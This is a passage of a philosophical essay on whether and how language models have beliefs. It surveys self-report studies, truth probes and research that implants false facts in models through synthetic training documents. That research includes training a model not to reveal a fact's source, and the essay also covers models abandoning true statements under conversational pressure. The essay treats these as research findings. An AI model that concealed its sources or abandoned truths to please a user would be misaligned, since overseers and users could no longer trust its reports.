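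In an earlier study, *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions. As a control, they trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. On simple tasks, the first model predicted its answers better than the second model did, which suggests that it used information that its past behaviour did not reveal. The advantage disappeared on more complex tasks.

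These experiments support trusting a model's reports about itself only for particular kinds of report, in conditions where someone has measured how often such reports are right. The experiments concern injected concepts and short predictions, and a model that can detect an injected concept of bread may still be unable to report why it gave in to a user.

### Statements about consciousness

Nobody can measure how often a system's reports about its own consciousness are right. Such a report is evidence only if a conscious system would be more or less likely to make it than one that was not conscious. Pretraining gives a model many human descriptions of pain, boredom and delight, so we would expect it to produce similar descriptions whether or not it felt anything. Developers can also train a model to deny being conscious, or to say that the question is open, without knowing the answer. If training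 would make a model deny consciousness 95 per cent of the time whether or not it was conscious, its denial would not be evidence either way.

Cameron Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, found that models told to attend to their own processing often claimed to have experiences. In one model, such claims became more common when the researchers suppressed internal features associated with deception and role-play, and rarer when they strengthened them. One possible explanation is that the model's usual denials of experience are insincere. Another is that suppressing those features makes the model write more like the people in its training data, who nearly always describe themselves as conscious. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to know what causes the claims and whether that cause has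 anything to do with experience.

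## Interpreting language models charitably

If a model's statements are a poor guide to its beliefs, an interpreter needs other evidence. Davidson's interpreter could stand beside Kurt and see whether it was raining when he spoke. A language model has no such shared surroundings, and it can continue a flat-earther's blog without holding any view about the Earth. Herrmann and Levinstein add that the usual ways of drawing out a person's beliefs fail here. Economists can pay people to report honestly how likely they think something is, but a model can't receive payment and may not care about money. But we can read every number inside a model, change any of them, and run it again from exactly the same state. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for beliefs inside the model.

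### Four criteria

They are looking for a mechanism by which the model marks a sentence as true or false and uses the mark in working out what to write. They give four criteria, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

1. Accuracy: on questions that we would expect the model to get right, the marks are mostly correct.
2. Coherence: sentences that mean the same get the same mark, and the marks for "A", "not A" and "A and B" fit together.
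3. Uniformity: one way of reading the marks works for every subject, from cities to numbers.
4. Use: the model relies on the marks as one relies on beliefs, so that changing a mark changes its answers accordingly.

Herrmann and Levinstein connect the first criterion with the principle of charity. We ascribe beliefs to a model partly to explain why it performs so well. They argue that if its marks were mostly wrong and the errors made no difference to its performance, there would be no point in calling the marks beliefs.

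But Herrmann and Levinstein use charity for a different purpose than Davidson did. Davidson assumed that an interpreter can tell which sentences Kurt holds true, and he used charity to work out what those sentences mean. Herrmann and Levinstein take the meaning of "Paris is in France" for granted and use charity to find out which internal state amounts to holding it true.

They also restrict the criterion to suitable questions. Someone interpreting a foreigner starts with simple questions, such as whether there are chairs in the room, and leaves monetary policy for later. Similarly, the sentences used to test a model should be clearly true or clearly false, and a capable model should have learned which from its training text. This rules out sentences about free will, Keynesian economics and the benefits of multivitamins, although we would most like to know what a model thinks about questions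 of this kind.

A weaker criterion would require only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given what it has read, which is closer to Lewis's version of charity. Herrmann and Levinstein call this position tenable but reject it for practical purposes. Reasonableness is harder to test than truth, and it explains less, because success depends on true beliefs, not merely reasonable ones.

### Probes and the word "not"

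Researchers read the marks with a probe, a small separate program that receives some of the model's internal numbers after the model has processed a sentence, but not the sentence itself. The probe learns from labelled examples to tell true sentences from false ones. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that did this very accurately. None of their sentences, such as "Penguins can fly", contained the word "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, and guessing would score about 50. Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not solve the problem.

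A probe can fail like this if it has learned to detect something that merely accompanies truth in the original sentences:

| Sentence | True | Widely believed | Names often occur together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | No | Yes |
| The Great Wall is visible from the Moon | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two sentences cannot distinguish between the three properties. The third would reveal a probe that detects familiar pairs of names, because such a probe would label true negated sentences false and false ones true. We need sentences like the fourth to distinguish truth from popular belief.

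Later work suggests that the result depends on which part of the model is probed. A model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) probed all of them. The paper scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true sentence above a random false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is always backwards. In a Llama model with 32 layers, probes trained on plain sentences about cities scored close to 0 on negated ones between layers 4 and 10. The same kind of probe did well on both plain and negated sentences in the middle layers. The model seems to represent a sentence's wording first and its truth later.

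The result also depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain sentences about six topics and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on every topic with the two weakest models, both versions of Llama 2, and succeeded on every topic with the strongest, a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. Bao and colleagues concluded that the earlier failure came from the models rather than the probes. However, they counted any score above 0.5 as a success, which is a low standard for reading beliefs. More convincingly, probes scored at most 0.58 on a model with random weights but 1.0 on the same model after training, so the probes were not just creating the pattern they found.

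Rewording causes more trouble for coherence. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typing errors to sentences, rearranged their word order or translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered sentences, so a poor score could not be due to a probe having learned only the old wording. The less a sentence resembled ordinary text, the harder it was to separate truths from falsehoods. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), an "honesty direction" that had scored at least 0.9997 on the original questions scored between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases.

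A low score on a garbled sentence may only mean that the model did not understand it. Someone who cannot read a badly misspelled sentence about Paris can still have beliefs about Paris. Misunderstanding is a less plausible explanation for low scores on clear paraphrases, which a person with the belief would normally recognise as having the same meaning.

Models also don't represent truth in a fully uniform way across sentences. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on these sentences scored 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on the longer lists. So the model's activity contained information about whether the longer sentences were true, but not in the form that the two-city probe had learned to detect. The study tested only models with two to nine billion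 weights, and larger ones may be more uniform.

### Whether charity assumes what it finds

If we call a state a belief only when it is mostly accurate, it is no surprise that a model's beliefs are mostly accurate. This objection is correct about the test sentences. The researchers chose the state because it got those sentences right, so its success on them can't show that models believe truths.

But a thermometer maker does something similar. He marks the scale by putting the thermometer in melting ice and boiling water, whose temperatures he has to assume, and can then use it to discover a bath's temperature. In the same way, once researchers have identified a state using settled questions, they can look for it on other questions. Herrmann and Levinstein hope to detect systematically false beliefs this way.

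Suppose that a state marks 950 of 1,000 settled sentences correctly, and so meets the accuracy criterion. We then read it on 5,000 sentences about folk remedies, and it marks only 1,500 of them correctly. In total, 2,450 of the 6,000 marks are correct, or 41 per cent, so most of the beliefs we have read from the state are false. The criterion therefore guarantees that a model's beliefs are mostly true only for the settled sentences we started with, not overall.

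The comparison with a thermometer has a weakness, because we do not know that a model's state marks the same property for folk remedies as for capital cities, whereas mercury expands almost uniformly between water's freezing and boiling points. If the state marks what people commonly believe, its verdicts on folk remedies may all be correct, even for remedies that don't work. The same difficulty arose with the rabbit's alarm, which could be about foxes or about rustles.

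We can apply the criterion of use by altering the state and seeing what changes. If the model then makes different predictions about what people will say, but still gives a sick traveller the same advice, the state probably represents people's opinions. If its advice changes too, the state is a better candidate for belief. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark have tried a simpler version, altering a model's activity while it judged whether statements were true. But Herrmann and Levinstein point out that no comprehensive test exists, because nobody understands well enough how a model turns its information into output. A system that wanted to deceive us would also do better with true beliefs, but it would write very different things from an honest one.

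### Whether there is anything to interpret

An interpreter can use charity to decide which beliefs to ascribe to a believer, but not to establish that something is a believer, since a charitable reading of an encyclopedia would also yield mostly true beliefs.

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that researchers should explain AI systems by their attitudes to propositions, such as beliefs and desires. One of his aims is to keep a running log of a system's attitudes. He also says that a system has a "quasi-belief" if we can interpret its behaviour as a believer's, which leaves open whether it really believes anything. Dennett made a similar concession when he allowed us to speak of the mouse's "belief-analogues".

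Goldstein and Levinstein treat representing the world and being disposed to act as separate requirements for a mind. They argue that language models meet the main conditions that several theories set for representation, but find the evidence about action inconclusive. On their view, a successful probe would support the claim that a model meets the first requirement for belief, but not the second.

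Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think training can give a model's internal states the function of carrying information about the world. They find this most plausible for training on human preferences, but think learning to predict text may also give states this function in limited domains. Their view resembles Millikan's account of the beaver's slap, and like hers it does not imply that such states are mostly accurate.

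Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye, by contrast, hold that a model's outputs are meaningless. If they are right, we cannot learn what a model believes by interpreting what it writes. A probe could still separate true sentences from false ones, because people wrote the sentences and gave them their meaning. But Herrmann and Levinstein could no longer assume that "Paris is in France" means the same to the model as it does to us.

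Friedman and Duede (2026) ground interpretation in behaviour. On a purely behavioural view, the failures of probes matter much less. A system that reasoned, answered and acted as if Paris were in France would believe that it is, even if no single internal pattern marked that claim as true.

### Implanting false facts

Researchers can also test what a false belief does to a model by giving it one. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed description of a world in which a false claim was true, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. They had a separate language model turn this description into 40,000 documents, such as textbooks and news articles. They then mixed these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained a Llama model with 70 billion weights to predict the text.

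To measure how deeply the model believed the falsehood, they first checked whether it used the falsehood in related tasks, such as writing a program for a smart oven or estimating what bakeries spend on maintenance. They also challenged the model by telling it that its training had included something false or by having a second model argue with it. Finally, they used probes to compare the falsehood with things the model had learned in the ordinary way.

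After training, the model used most of the falsehoods in its work and defended them in debate. Another model trained in the same way did not reliably abandon them when it reasoned for longer. When the model was only given a falsehood in its prompt, it acted on the claim but often gave it up when challenged.

Falsehoods that contradicted basic knowledge were the exception. A model trained to think that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. It is hard to say whether this model believed the law, because it met the criterion of use when solving problems but failed the criterion of coherence across the two tasks.

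Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes to pick out implanted falsehoods. The probes missed every falsehood about events after the model's training data ended and three of five about earlier events, but caught the rest. Catching a falsehood does not prove that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected traces of this wording.

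These results fit Davidson's view quite well. A cook can be wrong about one temperature because she is right about ovens, cakes and heat, but it is much harder to be wrong about gravity while remaining right about orbits, tides and falling apples. A simpler explanation is that the model had already been trained on far more text supporting the true law than the experimenters could supply against it. The difficulty of teaching a well-informed model something false doesn't show that no believer could believe it.

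Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid training a new model for each falsehood. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, stating each fact in a special tag before its documents, and then put new false facts in the tag. They counted an answer as a success if it relied on the fact without mentioning where the fact came from. Training on 10,000 facts raised the success rate on simple questions from 9 to 86 per cent. Facts that contradicted basic knowledge were again hard to implant, and the model abandoned the false facts more easily when challenged than models trained on a single falsehood did.

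The single-falsehood models instead became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river, even though nobody had trained them on those examples. Teaching a model one falsehood can therefore damage its judgement about unrelated matters. This is a practical reason to expect widespread error to be harmful, but it doesn't make such error inconceivable.

Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded their model for not mentioning the tag. Its success rate rose further, but they warn that it may only have learned not to reveal its source. They looked for signs of doubt by measuring how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the model's internal activity as it answered. These words appeared much less strongly than in the original model, which is some evidence that the trained model was not just pretending.

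### Beliefs that give way in conversation

Davidson's argument suggests that some beliefs should be very hard to give up, because so many others depend on them. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested five candidates for such beliefs, including that two and two make four and that the Earth is not flat. They questioned eight models in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026. Each model first rejected a false statement. The user then tried 20 strategies in a single conversation to get the model to accept it, such as appealing to friendship or arguing that the model could not know anything it had merely learned from text. None of the strategies offered evidence about the statement itself.

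Every model at some point accepted the falsehood or withheld judgement. The newer models often resisted appeals to friendship but were more vulnerable to philosophical argument. They first conceded that their confidence only reflected their training, and later that they could not vouch for the fact. Sokol and colleagues concluded that the five propositions did not function as core beliefs under these conditions.

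They used a generous criterion for giving way, running each conversation five times and recording a failure at a turn if it happened in any of the five runs. A model that gave way on only 2 per cent of turns would still have an 87 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 100 turns, if the turns were independent. They also did not test people, some of whom might also give way by the twentieth turn.

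An interpreter following the principle of humanity would hesitate to take the model at its word, because people often say things they don't believe to please a friend or end an argument. Sokol and colleagues told the models not to answer hypothetically and excluded answers that openly did so, but they accept that they could not detect models that pretended without saying so. If a model has just agreed that the Earth is flat, one could ask it how long it takes to fly from Chile to Australia, which lie almost at opposite edges of the usual flat-Earth map. If it gives the normal flight time, it probably still believes the Earth is round.

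### A model trained on a false history

None of these experiments tests whether a believer could be wrong about most things, because the models had all been trained on ordinary text first. Herrmann and Levinstein briefly mention an experiment that would test this. Developers choose a model's training text, so they could act like Descartes's demon, an imaginary being that deceives a person about everything. Herrmann and Levinstein think a model trained on specially written text might have beliefs that were not at all accurate, and that reasonableness might then be a better criterion than accuracy.

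Suppose a team writes an enormous library in which Napoleon wins the Battle of Waterloo and rules Europe until 1840. Its letters, newspapers and textbooks agree about 10,000 events that never happened, and a new model is trained on nothing else. We have little reason to think that training would correct the model's errors. Krestnikov's small models showed no bias toward original names over consistently swapped ones, and this model's training data doesn't even contain the originals. Suppose also that the model's internal marks are coherent, that one probe can read them on every subject, and that they guide its answers.

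The model would have some true beliefs, as Davidson would insist. No one could make sense of the library without believing, correctly, that soldiers eat, that rivers are wet and that 1815 came before 1840. But if the marks cover the 10,000 false events and 2,000 truths of this kind, 83 per cent of the model's beliefs are false. That figure depends on how we count beliefs, as it would for any believer, but the team could always raise it by adding more false battles.

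A defender of the constitutive claim would find it hard to deny that the model has beliefs, because ascribing beliefs to it predicts what it says so well. If we suppose that it believes Napoleon won, we can predict that it will say his enemies lost, date his death after 1815, and expect French monuments on the battlefield. It is therefore an intentional system by Dennett's own test. If we ascribed true beliefs about Napoleon to it instead, our predictions would fail.

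The defender could also say that the model has mostly true beliefs about the library. This has some appeal under Davidson's rule about usual causes, because sentences in the library regularly produced the state, just as a computer produced the thoughts of the brain that had always been in a vat. It also fits a model that only predicts text, since the state's only role is to help the model predict what the library contains.

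But the team took the name "Napoleon" from the real man. If a girl grew up with the same library and believed what she read, we would say she was wrong about Napoleon rather than right about some books. The comparison is imperfect, because the girl has learned other words from people and things around her and the model has not. It would fail altogether if the team had also made up all the names. A model that had read only about invented emperors of invented countries would have beliefs about a story, and it is hard to see which part of our world it would be wrong about.

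I think the best way to decide is to see what the model does when the library and the world disagree. Suppose a developer connects it to a camera and asks it to find Napoleon's victory arch in Brussels, which the library describes in detail. It directs the camera to the street the library gives and finds no arch. If it concludes that someone has pulled the arch down, or that its books were wrong, then it was using its earlier state as a belief about Brussels, and that belief was false. A belief about the library would have given it no reason to expect an arch in the street. One could reply that the camera changed what the state was about, but the model used the state to choose the street before it had seen anything.

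So if a model only predicts text, interpreting its beliefs as true beliefs about the library is at least as good as interpreting them as mostly false beliefs about history. Once a model acts in the world and revises its beliefs in response to what happens, we have better reason to say that its beliefs about history are mostly false. That would be a counterexample to the claim that nothing could have mostly false beliefs, although the model would still need true beliefs about soldiers and rivers to have any beliefs about battles.

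Whether a believer's beliefs must be mostly true matters for theories on which a being has moral status because it has beliefs and desires. If they must be, a developer could ensure that a system had no moral status by training it on falsehoods. This seems wrong, because we think that a girl whose family has deceived her all her life can complain that she believes what they told her. These theories also require desires, and a probe that separates true sentences from false ones gives no evidence of desires.
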